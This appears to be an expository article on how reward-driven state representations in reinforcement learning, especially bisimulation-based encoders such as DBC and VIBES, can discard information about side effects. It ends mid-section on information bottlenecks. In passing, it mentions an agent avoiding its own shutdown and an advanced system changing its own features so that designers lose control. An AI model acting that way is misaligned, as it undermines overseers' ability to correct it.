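# Distractor-Invariant Representations and the Detection of Side Effects

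## What is a side effect, and what must an agent represent to notice one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, a number its designers assign to what happens. Many agents work from camera images, and most of what a camera records is irrelevant to the task. Researchers therefore train agents to ignore irrelevant detail, and they test the result by, for example, playing videos behind a simulated robot and checking that it still walks. AI safety researchers try to keep agents from doing damage that the reward doesn't cover, such as breaking a vase in a robot's way. The two aims can conflict. If the vase doesn't affect the reward, training an agent to ignore irrelevant detail may leave it with no representation of the vase, and so no record that it broke anything.

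### States, observations and codes

The usual mathematical model of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, a transition rule $P(s' \mid s,a)$ for the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 that makes later reward count for less. Within the model, the state is a complete description of the world, so once the current state and action are known, the past doesn't help predict what happens next. The agent acts by a policy $\pi$, which gives each action a probability. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, where the return is the discounted sum $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$ The value $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onwards, and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in $s$.

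A robot receives an observation $o$, such as a camera frame or a short stack of frames, rather than the state itself. A neural network called the encoder, $\phi$, turns the observation into a short vector, the code $z = \phi(o)$, which the policy takes as input instead of the image. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) describes what the field wants from an encoder. The code should be small, carry enough information for a good policy, and not vary with noise or distractions. In the survey's example of a self-driving car, the code can leave out the colour of the buildings and the species of roadside trees, but it must keep the traffic lights and the pedestrians. Surplus information slows learning and makes a policy generalise worse to new surroundings.

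The drawback is that different states can be merged, meaning that they get the same code. A policy, or anything else that reads the code, cannot use it to tell merged states apart.

### Changes that the reward leaves out

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) gave the standard example of a side effect in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. A robot is rewarded for moving a box across a room, and it will probably knock over a vase of water that stands on the shortest path. They wrote that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment", and that an agent optimising it may do major damage for a tiny gain. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but that doesn't protect the electrical socket, the walls or anything else nobody thought of.

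A side effect is a change that the agent causes, that its reward does not reflect and that people may care about. If the wind blows over a vase, that is not a side effect. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) uses a narrower definition, which counts only effects that would still occur if an oracle supplied the best possible policy for the given reward. This definition excludes plain clumsiness, and more training does not prevent the effects it includes, because the fault lies in the reward. Some side effects are harmless and a few are welcome, but Amodei and colleagues expect them to be bad on average, because people have often arranged their surroundings the way they like them.

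*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned the problem into a small test. The agent moves around a board of at most ten by ten cells, gets 50 points for reaching a goal cell and loses one point per step. A box blocks the way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it can't be moved again, and a slightly longer route pushes it somewhere the agent can push it back from. The designers also keep a second score, hidden from the agent, which deducts 10 points for a box in a corner and 5 for a box against a wall. Across the paper's suite of tests, two standard agents of the time learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did badly on the hidden scores wherever the two differed. Leike and colleagues expected this because neither agent was designed to handle the difference.

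Language-model agents that operate office software have the same problem. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests 11 models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, using an automatic checker that compares every change a model makes with a list of changes the user authorised. In one kind of task, the user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the violation is to comment on the linked internal ticket as well. Models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. The second figure includes deliberately ambiguous requests, for which the goal counts as met whatever the model does and any change before a clarifying question counts as a violation. On the unambiguous tasks, the share was 4.1%. The checker does not measure whether unauthorised changes caused harm.

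That checker works from a complete log of changes. A robot with a camera has no such log. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) points out that whether a robot can observe its own side effects depends on its sensors and state representation. The paper separates observing a change from recognising it as undesirable. For example, a robot may register the scratch it left on a wall without knowing that people dislike scratches. Most technical work on side effects concentrates on recognition, looking for a general penalty that will discourage scratches without anyone having to list them. This work mostly assumes that the scratch appears somewhere in the data.

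### How a penalty is built

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split such a penalty into two design choices: a baseline state $b_t$ to compare the present with, and a measure $d$ of how far the present deviates from it. At each step the agent receives

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \lambda \, d(s_{t+1}, b_{t+1}),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the price of deviation. With a suitable $\lambda$ the robot walks round the vase, which costs it a little time, and a cooking robot still breaks eggs for an omelette, because the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty.

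The obvious baseline is the agent's starting state, but it fails when the world changes on its own. In a toy sushi restaurant, an agent with this baseline takes a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a diner from eating it, because an eaten dish would be an irreversible change from the starting state. Comparing instead with what would have happened if the agent had never acted fixes this problem but creates another. Suppose the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt that would have carried it to destruction. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so after collecting the reward, the agent can lower its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

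*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) makes a new comparison between acting and not acting at every step. Doing so removes that incentive, but catching delayed damage requires a forward simulation. Even the simulation leaves gaps. In an example from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and afterwards has no reason to close it. Lindner and colleagues regard the choice of baseline as unsolved.

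As for the measure $d$, an early candidate was the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. It reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so a hundred broken vases cost no more than one. Relative reachability, from the 2018 paper, repairs this. Write $\mathrm{Reach}(x;y)$ for how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$, with 1 for a state it is already in and 0 for one it can never reach. Then

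$$d_{RR}(s_t,b_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(\mathrm{Reach}(b_t;s) - \mathrm{Reach}(s_t;s),\, 0\big).$$

The penalty is the loss of access compared with the baseline, averaged over all states of the world. In a room with several vases where everything else is reversible and travel time does not count, breaking one vase puts half of all states out of reach, so the penalty is 1/2. Breaking a second puts half of the remaining states out of reach, which raises the penalty to 3/4.

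Attainable utility preservation (AUP), due to Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random, and $Q_i(s,a)$ is the best return the agent could get on the $i$-th of them after taking action $a$. With $\varnothing$ for doing nothing,

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \big| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \big|.$$

An action is penalized if it changes how well the agent could pursue other goals, for better or worse. Gains are penalized because an agent that avoids its own shutdown becomes better able to pursue nearly every goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. Before subtracting the penalty from the reward, Turner and colleagues divide it by a scale factor, such as the sum of the $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$, so that the result does not depend on the size of the auxiliary rewards.

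The future-tasks reward of the 2020 paper is a bonus where the other two are charges:

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s_T,b_T) = \beta\, D(s_T) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i^*(s_T,b_T).$$

The agent gets a bonus for leaving the world in a state where it could still complete whatever task comes next, if that task would also have been possible had it done nothing. In the formula for this bonus, $F(i)$ is the probability of future task $i$, $V_i^*$ is the value of that task to an agent starting from $s_T$ while a reference agent starts from the baseline, $\beta$ is a weight, and $D$ equals 1 when the current task ends and $1-\gamma$ before that. In deterministic environments, the bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

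All of these formulas take the state $s$ as their argument. This caused no problem in the gridworlds where they were first tested, because the agent looked up each configuration of the board in a table that had an entry for every position of the box.

### A distance needs a description

Outside a gridworld, someone has to decide what $s$ includes. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) treats this as the fundamental difficulty. Everything an AI does or fails to do rearranges particles across the whole future, so a literal physical comparison of two worlds always finds an enormous difference. A useful distance has to ignore differences that matter little, such as a president's atoms being slightly to the left of where they would have been, and still detect important ones, such as the AI having seized control of the planet.

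Their proposal is to describe a world by a very large number of well-chosen variables and to treat two worlds as equivalent when every variable has the same value in both. This sorts all possible worlds into cells $c$, and the penalty is the largest gap

$$\max_c \big| P(c \mid \text{AI on}) - P(c \mid \text{AI off}) \big|.$$

A change that leaves the world in the same cell is not penalized. The scheme is meant to ignore changes at the level of atoms, but whether it detects larger changes depends on which variables define the cells. Armstrong and Levinstein want millions or billions of variables, as varied as possible, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io, and the closing prices in Shanghai. They include these because they are unrelated to the AI's task, and an AI that leaves them all unchanged has presumably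 not taken over the world.

A trained encoder also sorts the world into cells, one for each code. But training for reward tends to fill the code with variables that help the task, so Io would be among the first details left out. Amodei and colleagues warned that a penalty may be very sensitive to representation. For example, a spinning fan is constant under one description and constantly changing under another. Lindner and colleagues add that an advanced system might perform better by changing its own features, in which case the designers would lose control over how coarse the description is. Armstrong and Levinstein raise the same danger as an open issue, asking what would happen if changing how the penalty's inputs are pre-processed could change what the penalty means.

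AUP depends less directly than the other methods on how the world is described, because it compares abilities instead of measuring the distance between two worlds. It still has to compute those abilities from some description of the world.

### The curtain and the bird

*Denoised MDPs* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022), a paper on learning world models that leave out distractions, describes a scene that illustrates the conflict. A person wakes up and wants as much sunlight in the room as possible. Opening the curtain frightens off a bird resting nearby. The weather is fine, and far away a plane crosses the sky. The scene contains four kinds of information, depending on whether a variable is controllable and whether it is reward-relevant. A variable is controllable if the agent's actions can influence it, and exogenous if it evolves regardless of them. It is reward-relevant if it affects present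 or future reward, directly or through other variables, and otherwise reward-irrelevant.

| | Reward-relevant | Reward-irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| **Controllable** | the curtain | the bird |
| **Exogenous** | the weather | the plane |

Of the bird's kind of information Wang and colleagues write that it can be "safely discarded", and for the purpose of maximising reward they are right. Let $x$ stand for the curtain, $y$ for the weather and $u$ for the bird. The next $x$ depends on $x$ and the action, the next $y$ depends only on $y$, and the next $u$ may depend on all of them. The reward is a sum $r_x(x) + r_y(y)$. The return therefore splits into a part from the weather, which no action can change, and a part from the curtain, which forms a complete MDP of its own. The best policy for that smaller MDP is the best policy for the whole scene, and $u$ appears nowhere in it. The bird may respond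 to everything, but nothing except the bird responds to the bird. (The weather drops out only because its contribution to reward is a separate term. A driver cannot ignore traffic lights on the same grounds.)

The bird is also a textbook side effect. The agent drove it away, its absence does not change the reward, and somebody may have liked having it there. Any side effect that never affects the reward belongs in the same cell of the table. So do many things that nobody minds, such as the dust that comes off the curtain, and the agent cannot use the reward to distinguish the dust from the bird.

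Relative reachability does detect the loss when it is given the full scene. Suppose the curtain is either open or shut and the bird is either present or gone, which makes four states. Suppose also that the bird stays as long as the curtain is shut and never returns once it has fled. If the agent had done nothing, it could still reach the state with the curtain shut and the bird present, but after opening the curtain it no longer can. The other states are all still reachable because the curtain can close again, so the penalty, ignoring travel time, is 1/4, all of it due to the bird. Would any of this penalty remain if it were computed from codes that leave out the bird?

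## How does bisimulation teach an agent which images to treat as the same?

An encoder learns to leave out a bird during training because the training rule treats two scenes as the same whenever they lead to the same rewards. One family of such rules comes from bisimulation, a theory of when two processes behave alike. Computer scientists began developing it around 1980 to reason about programs that run at the same time.

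### Grouping states by the rewards they lead to

Larsen and Skou extended the theory to processes that involve chance in 1991, and Givan, Dean and Greig added rewards in 2003, which made it usable for MDPs. They wanted to shrink planning problems. *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, 2019) gives a simple example. An agent looks for the shortest path through a grid, and each move has a 50% chance of taking it to an exact copy of the grid on another level. The copy doubles the number of states, but a planner gains nothing by telling the two levels apart.

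A bisimulation relation sorts the states into groups. Any two states $s_i$ and $s_j$ in the same group must satisfy two conditions for every action $a$:

$$r(s_i,a) = r(s_j,a), \qquad P(G \mid s_i,a) = P(G \mid s_j,a) \ \text{ for every group } G.$$

The action must earn the same reward from both states and lead to the same groups with the same probabilities, though not necessarily to the same states. Many ways of sorting the states meet these conditions, including the useless one that gives every state its own group. Planners want the coarsest sorting, the one with the fewest groups. *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) had already adapted an algorithm for simplifying automata to find it. The later version by Givan, Dean and Greig starts with all the states in one group and splits any group whose members differ in reward or in the groups they lead to,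 until no such group remains.

In the four-state example of the curtain and the bird, the reward depends only on the curtain, so the first split separates the open states from the shut ones. The next step compares "shut, bird present" with "shut, bird gone". From either state, opening the curtain leads to the open group, and leaving it alone leads to the shut group, so the two states stay together. No further split is needed, and the procedure ends with two groups, open and shut.

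Bisimulation doesn't separate states with the bird from states without it, even though it compares states under every action, including the one that frightens the bird. The bird's departure is a move between two states in the same group, and only moves between groups count. If the designer had added even a tiny reward for birdsong, the first round would have separated these states.

### From a relation to a distance

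The definition is fragile because it requires exact equality. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012; first presented in 2004) shows this with four states and a single action. Only one state gives a reward, and two others lead to it with probabilities $1-p$ and $1-q$. If $p$ and $q$ differ in the tenth decimal place, the two states are not bisimilar, although any planner could treat them alike. Since people usually estimate such probabilities from data, exact matches almost never occur.

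Ferns and colleagues therefore replaced the yes-or-no relation with a distance, the bisimulation metric. In the form that later work uses,

$$d(s_i,s_j) = \max_a \Big[ (1-c)\,\big|r(s_i,a)-r(s_j,a)\big| + c\, W_1\big(P(\cdot \mid s_i,a),\, P(\cdot \mid s_j,a);\, d\big) \Big].$$

The first term is the difference in immediate reward, and the second is the difference in where the action leads. The number $c$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts relative to the present. The maximum selects the action for which the two states differ most.

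$W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, between two probability distributions. Picture the first distribution as heaps of earth on the possible next states, and the second as holes to fill. Moving a unit of earth from state $x$ to state $y$ takes $d(x,y)$ units of work, and $W_1$ is the least work needed to fill every hole. Bertran, Talbott and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Embedding of Semantic Similarity in Control Policies via Entangled Bisimulation*, give an example of what minimizing the work achieves. Suppose two states both lead to $x$ or $y$ with equal probability. The heaps already fill the holes, so $W_1$ is zero. Averaging the distance between independently drawn next states would instead give $\tfrac12 d(x,y)$, so two states that behave identically would be treated as different purely because of chance.

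Because $d$ appears on both sides of the definition, we compute it in rounds, starting from a guess that every distance is zero. Putting that guess into the right-hand side gives a new $d$ that contains only differences in immediate reward. The second round adds reward differences one step ahead, the third adds those two steps ahead, and so on. Each round shrinks the gap between any two guesses to at most $c$ times its previous size, so, as *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2012) proves, all starting guesses converge to the same distance, called the fixed point. Two states are at distance zero exactly when they are bisimilar, a theorem restated in *Methods for computing state similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (2012). The bird's presence or absence still adds no distance, because every round starts from reward differences and the bird never produces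 one.

### How a delayed difference fades

Suppose two states behave identically except that, $k$ steps from now, one of them pays 1 more unit of reward, once. At the moment of payment, the distance is $1-c$. Each step back in time multiplies it by $c$, so the two starting states are

$$d = (1-c)\,c^{k}$$

apart. With $c = 0.99$, an immediate difference gives 0.01. A difference 100 steps away gives about 0.0037, and one 500 steps away about 0.00007. By comparison, two states that differ by 1 unit at every step forever are at distance 1.

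These small distances are never exactly zero in the exact metric, but training a neural network to reproduce them does little to make it get them right. If the loss is the squared error, treating the two states as identical adds 0.0001 to the loss when the difference is immediate and about 0.000000004 when it is 500 steps away. When a robot breaks a tool it will need much later, the break is relevant to reward, but training may still do almost nothing to make the robot's encoder represent it.

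For an agent that only wants reward, the fading is appropriate. Ferns and colleagues proved that when $c$ is at least as large as the discount factor $\gamma$,

$$|V^*(s_i)-V^*(s_j)| \le \frac{d(s_i,s_j)}{1-c},$$

where $V^*$ is the value under the best policy. In the example with $\gamma = c$, the two sides are equal: a unit of reward 500 steps away is worth 0.0066 today. States that are close in the metric are close in value, so a planner can choose a tolerance and merge everything within it at a known cost in reward. The theorem gives no limit on any other cost.

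### Dropping the actions the agent doesn't take

The maximum over actions causes two difficulties. With continuous actions, such as the torques on a robot's joints, nobody can compute it exactly. Castro also calls the metric pessimistic, because the maximum lets a single bad action drive two states far apart. In one of Castro's examples, two states have the same optimal value, $10K$, but the optimal action is labeled $a$ in one and $b$ in the other. Because the metric compares actions with the same label, it puts the states $10K$ apart.

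Castro's alternative is the on-policy bisimulation metric, which averages over the actions that the current policy $\pi$ would choose:

$$d^{\pi}(s_i,s_j) = \big|r^{\pi}_{s_i}-r^{\pi}_{s_j}\big| + \gamma\, W_1\big(P^{\pi}_{s_i}, P^{\pi}_{s_j};\, d^{\pi}\big).$$

Here $r^\pi_s$ is the expected reward in $s$ under the policy, and $P^\pi_s$ is the resulting distribution over next states. (Castro drops the factor $1-c$, which only changes the scale.) The distance limits how much two states can differ in value under $\pi$, not under the best policy. Castro argues that actions the policy never takes should not affect the comparison, but concedes that worst-case comparison is desirable in some applications, and gives the example of guaranteeing safe behaviour.

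A workshop robot might have a power drill that works in one state and is broken in another. Using the drill would earn a reward of 10 in the first state and nothing in the second, but the robot's current policy does the job with a screwdriver. With $c = 0.99$, the original metric puts the states at least 0.1 apart. The on-policy metric puts them at distance zero, so an encoder trained to match it may give both states the same encoding, in which case breaking the drill wouldn't change the encoding. Both metrics ignore differences that no action could turn into reward, but the on-policy metric also ignores lost opportunities that the current policy wouldn't have used. Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation are meant to keep such opportunities open.

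A more drastic failure occurs when rewards are rare. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, write $c_R$ for the weight on reward differences and $c_T$ for the weight on transitions, and prove that

$$\max_{i,j} d^{\pi}(s_i,s_j) \le \frac{c_R}{1-c_T}\, \max_{i,j}\big|r^{\pi}_{s_i}-r^{\pi}_{s_j}\big|.$$

Early in training, an agent may not have found any reward. The right-hand side is then zero, so the correct on-policy distance between any two states is also zero. An encoder that learns this distance perfectly gives every image the same code, which can leave the policy unable to find the reward that would make the codes differ.

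Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong counter this with two additions. The agent gets an extra reward for reaching places it predicts badly, and a second network is trained to predict the action taken between two successive codes, which forces the codes to keep some of what the agent controls. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead replaces the actual reward difference with a difference between random samples from a learned reward predictor. The predictor's spread has a minimum, so the expected distance stays above zero even where all rewards are zero. This prevents total collapse, but the guaranteed separation comes from noise in the predictor and does not depend on which objects are in the scene.

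### Deep Bisimulation for Control, step by step

The early algorithms needed a list of all states, which rules out camera images. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020) made the idea work for images in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, with a method called Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC). Many encoders of the time learned by reconstruction, in which a second network had to redraw the image from the code, so the code had to keep clouds and buildings along with the road. DBC skips reconstruction and trains the encoder so that the distance between two codes equals the on-policy bisimulation distance between the two situations.

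For a pair of observations with codes $z_i$ and $z_j$, actions $a_i$ and $a_j$, and rewards $r_i$ and $r_j$, the training loss is

$$J(\phi) = \Big( \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert_1 - |r_i-r_j| - \gamma\, W_2\big(\hat P(\cdot \mid \bar z_i,a_i),\, \hat P(\cdot \mid \bar z_j,a_j)\big) \Big)^2.$$

The first term, the sum of the absolute differences between the entries of the two codes, is the distance that the encoder currently produces. The other two terms make up the distance it should produce. $\hat P$ is a small world model that takes a code and an action and predicts the next code as a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution with a mean and a spread. Zhang and colleagues use $W_2$, a relative of $W_1$ built on squared distances, because for two Gaussians it has a simple formula:

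$$W_2^2 = \lVert \mu_i-\mu_j \rVert_2^2 + \lVert \Sigma_i^{1/2}-\Sigma_j^{1/2} \rVert_F^2,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which describes the spread. The bars over $z$ mark codes that the training step holds fixed, so that the encoder moves towards the target and doesn't move the target towards itself.

Training repeats one cycle:

1. The encoder turns the current images into a code of 50 numbers, the policy chooses an action, and the agent stores what happened in a memory of up to a million steps.
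2. The program draws 128 stored steps at random and pairs them with a shuffled copy of the same batch.
3. It updates the policy with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The part of that algorithm that estimates values also adjusts the encoder.
4. It updates the encoder on the pairs, using the loss $J$.
5. It updates the world model so that its prediction comes closer to the code that actually followed.

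Two frames may show a simulated robot in the same pose, taking the same action, with different videos playing behind it. An untrained encoder gives the frames different codes. Their rewards are equal, so the target for the distance between their codes is $\gamma$ times the distance between the predicted next codes. If the predicted codes are about as far apart as the current ones and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the target is about 1% smaller than the current distance. The encoder moves the codes closer, which makes the next target smaller again, and over many rounds the difference between the videos disappears from the codes. Only a difference in reward, now or later, can keep two codes apart, so the difference between a whole vase and a broken one disappears in the same way if it never affects the reward.

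Zhang and colleagues derive a limit on what this costs. If the encoder merges states that lie within $\epsilon$ of one another, and its distances are wrong by at most $\mathcal{L}$, then

$$|V^*(s)-V^*(\phi(s))| \le \frac{2\epsilon + 2\mathcal{L}}{(1-\gamma)(1-c)}.$$

The limit is loose. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma$ and $c$ are both 0.99, returns lie between 0 and 100. Even with perfectly learned distances, a tolerance $\epsilon$ of 0.01 then allows an error of 200, so the theorem guarantees nothing. To guarantee an error of at most 1, $\epsilon$ must be at most 0.00005, which is less than the distance produced by the unit of reward 500 steps away. The vase and the bird don't affect the limit, because an encoder that merges states differing only in these respects makes no error in value.

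DBC's implementation also departs from its theory. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong note that it measures distance between codes differently from distance between predictions, uses $W_2$ where the theory has $W_1$, and relies on a learned model of the dynamics. These changes break the conditions of the earlier proof that a unique metric exists. Zhang and colleagues do prove convergence, but only for a policy that keeps improving, and Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong doubt that this holds when the policy depends on an encoder that is still changing. Bertran and colleagues found another flaw. DBC samples the two actions of a pair independently, so when it compares a state with itself, the actions and rewards can differ, which makes the target distance positive instead of zero. Because the theorems describe an ideal encoder, researchers have to measure what a trained one discards.

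Later methods apply the same principle in different ways. For example, *Robust Representation Learning by Clustering with Bisimulation Metrics for Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that learns a set of typical codes, called prototypes, and assigns each observation to the prototypes nearest to it in an approximate bisimulation distance. The method then learns similar codes for observations in the same cluster, whatever is in the background.

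### What DBC achieved in 2020

Zhang and colleagues first tested DBC on simulated robots from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of movement tasks, with three kinds of background. On plain backgrounds, a reconstruction-based method generally did best. When coloured circles drifted behind the robot, DBC's scores held steady while those of the other methods began to fall. On natural video backgrounds, DBC did substantially better than the methods based on reconstruction or on telling images apart. An agent trained with the circles also coped with the videos, which it had never seen.

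To see what information the codes had lost, the researchers averaged the images from ten observations with neighbouring codes. The robot was sharp and the background was blurred, so the observations showed the robot in the same pose against different backgrounds.

They also tested whether an encoder trained on one task could be used for others. They trained an encoder while a two-legged robot learned to walk, then froze the encoder and used its output to train new policies for standing and running. Both new policies worked. The three tasks depend on much the same variables, especially the robot's posture and speed.

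The most realistic test used CARLA, a driving simulator. The agent had to drive as far as it could along a motorway in 1,000 time steps, among 20 other vehicles, with five roof cameras covering 300 degrees. Zhang and colleagues compared DBC with soft actor-critic working directly from the images and with DeepMDP, which also learns a world model in codes. These are averages over 100 episodes after 100,000 training steps:

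| | Soft actor-critic | DeepMDP | DBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 12% | 17% | 24% |
| Distance driven (m) | 123.2 | 106.7 | 179.0 |
| Crash intensity | 4604 | 1958 | 2673 |
| Average steering | 16.6% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| Average braking | 1.3% | 4.3% | 1.6% |

DBC drove furthest and succeeded most often, but its crash intensity was more than a third higher than DeepMDP's. This may be because it drove further. If the figure is a total for each episode, DBC's crash intensity was about 15 units per metre, compared with about 18 for DeepMDP. Each method was trained only three times, and DBC has done much worse on later, harder benchmarks.

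In the driving task, the agent's reward at each step was the number of metres it had advanced, minus the amount it steered, minus 0.0001 times the impulse of any collision in newton-seconds. Stopping a 1,500-kilogram car from 10 metres per second takes 15,000 newton-seconds, so the penalty for such a crash is 1.5, the same as the reward for driving 1.5 metres. A crash therefore reduces the agent's total reward mainly by stopping the car from advancing.

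### Objects on the floor and obstacles on the road

A theorem in the DBC paper about reusing an encoder shows how the method treats things outside the reward. Zhang and colleagues divide the state into variables and draw arrows from causes to effects. The variables relevant to the reward are its causal ancestors, meaning those from which some path of arrows leads to the reward. The theorem states that an ideal bisimulation encoder keeps information about all of these ancestors, so it can be used for any new reward that depends on a subset of them. The proof shows that changing an ancestor can change the encoding, while changing anything else leaves the bisimulation distance at zero.

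Zhang and colleagues write that an encoder trained for walking should be good for running, but not for picking up objects, because "those objects will be ignored by the learned representation". They mean this as a limit on reuse, but it also implies that the encoder can miss side effects, such as a walking robot kicking things over. As long as an object doesn't affect the robot's gait, its position and condition are not ancestors of the reward, so the ideal encoder gives the same code before and after the kick. The encoder has to represent an object big enough to trip over while it is in the way, but once the robot has knocked it aside, its condition may no longer affect the reward.

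This prediction comes from the theorem, not from an experiment. The transfer tests covered standing and running, where the theorem guarantees success, but not a task with objects, where it predicts failure. The proof also uses a metric that takes the maximum over all actions, while the program learns the on-policy version. A trained encoder may therefore drop some ancestors of the reward, such as the drill that the current policy doesn't use. But an imperfectly trained encoder may also keep traces of objects that it should discard according to the theorem.

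The other remark is in the caption to a map of the driving agent's codes. Zhang and colleagues plotted the codes in two dimensions with t-SNE, a technique that tries to keep neighbours together, and showed the camera images for nearby points. In one cluster, the images show an obstacle on the right. They write that whether it is a "dark wall, bright car, or truck is task-irrelevant" because the states are behaviourally equivalent.

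The caption is not quite right by the strict definition. A car may drive on and clear the way, unlike a wall, so the two lead to different futures and rewards. They are only approximately equivalent, over a short stretch of road. The map also doesn't prove that the encoder merged them, since points that look close in two dimensions can still differ in the full code, and the map dates from early in training, after 10,000 steps. But the caption is fair as a description of the reward, which depends on the force of an impact and the progress lost. If hitting a wall and hitting a car full of people involve the same force and the same lost progress, the agent receives the same reward for both.

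In another cluster on the same map, the agent's car has flipped onto its side. The caption describes these states as equally stuck and low in value, and the colour of the surrounding walls as irrelevant. If the car can never earn reward again, the exact metric treats these states as identical, whatever else differs between them, including the condition of any vehicle the car hit on the way. The designers could add a penalty for hitting occupied vehicles, which would give the encoder a training signal for telling a car from a wall, but as with the vase, this works only for harms they have thought of.

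Few papers on bisimulation warn about this, but Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong do. They write that removing distractions "can remove information that the agent deems unrelated to the task", and this could lead to unsafe decisions in situations the agent hasn't met before.

### Learning the groups without a distance

Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, went back from distances to groups. Their method, VIBES, replaces the part of Dreamer, a leading family of world-model agents, that learns by redrawing the image. It trains an encoder, a model of how codes change, a model of reward, and a fourth network called the adversary. The encoder and the two models try to maximise

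$$\mathbb{E} \sum_t \left[ \log \frac{\hat p(z_t \mid z_{t-1},a_{t-1})}{\hat q(z_t \mid z_{<t},o_{<t},a_{<t})} + \log \hat p(r_t \mid z_t,a_t) \right].$$

The last term rewards codes from which the reward model can predict the reward. The fraction compares two predictions of the next code. The numerator, $\hat p$, uses only the previous code and action, while the adversary's prediction, $\hat q$, uses the whole history of observations and actions. If the adversary predicts better, the previous code must be missing information that helps predict the next one, and training pushes the encoder to include it. The code is sufficient when the adversary has no advantage and the reward is as predictable from the code as from the history. Freed and colleagues prove that if perfect sufficiency is attainable and the training data cover all histories and actions, every optimal solution sorts histories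 into groups that satisfy the bisimulation conditions.

Freed and colleagues tested VIBES on six tasks from the Distracting Control Suite, which plays videos behind the robot, changes the robot's colour and moves the camera. After 500,000 steps, VIBES had an average return of 701 with background videos that the agents had not seen in training. The best earlier method, HRSSM, combines a bisimulation loss with hiding parts of the image, and it reached 599. DreamerV3 reached 277 and DBC reached 68. VIBES still scored 606 without the adversary, so much of its advantage comes from other parts of the design. The largest gain was on a task in which an arm reaches for a target placed at random. The arm can't move the target, but the reward depends on it. Freed and colleagues suggest that the other methods mainly represent what the agent controls, and so represent the target poorly.

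On two tasks with a robot arm in front of photographed rooms, lifting a cube and turning a tap, VIBES showed no significant difference in performance from a version of DreamerV3 with three times as many learned parameters, but their codes differed greatly. For each camera frame, the researchers found the five frames from other episodes with the closest codes and counted how many showed the same room. On the cube task, 40.9% did for DreamerV3 and 8.0% for VIBES. An encoder that kept no information about the background would score about 1.1%, so VIBES had removed most of that information but not all of it.

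In the reaching task, its codes also seem to have lost some information about the robot. Frames with neighbouring codes often showed the arm and the target rotated together about the centre, so the code held the arm's position relative to the target, which is all the task needs, but apparently not the direction the arm pointed. That direction would matter if a glass stood on one side of the table. The evidence is a visual inspection of 20 examples, and it shows that the codes are close, not that they are identical.

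Freed and colleagues accept that "information discarded for one task may be essential for another", and that their encoder must be retrained when the reward changes. They also acknowledge that their theorem concerns some bisimulation, not necessarily the coarsest one. A code that copied the entire history, including the videos, would satisfy it too. A separate part of the design favours the coarsest grouping. The encoder outputs a list of 50 numbers with a fixed overall length, and the program adds random noise to each number before passing the list on. This limits how much information the code can carry, so keeping details that help to predict neither the reward nor the next code leaves less room for details that do.

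## What does an information bottleneck make an agent discard?

Freed and colleagues explain that a limit on how much information the code can hold pushes VIBES to discard the background. This limit is an information bottleneck, which many agents use without bisimulation. It makes the encoder trade off how useful a detail is against the amount of information needed to encode it.

### Paying for bits

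A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ between an observation $X$ and a code $Z$ is the average number of bits about $X$ that a reader gains from $Z$. Suppose the bird sits outside the window on half of all mornings. A code that is always right about whether it is there carries 1 bit about it, a code that is right nine times in ten carries 0.53 bits, and a code that does no better than guessing carries none. If the bird is there on 99 mornings in 100, even a perfect record carries only 0.08 bits, because the reader could nearly always have guessed correctly without it.

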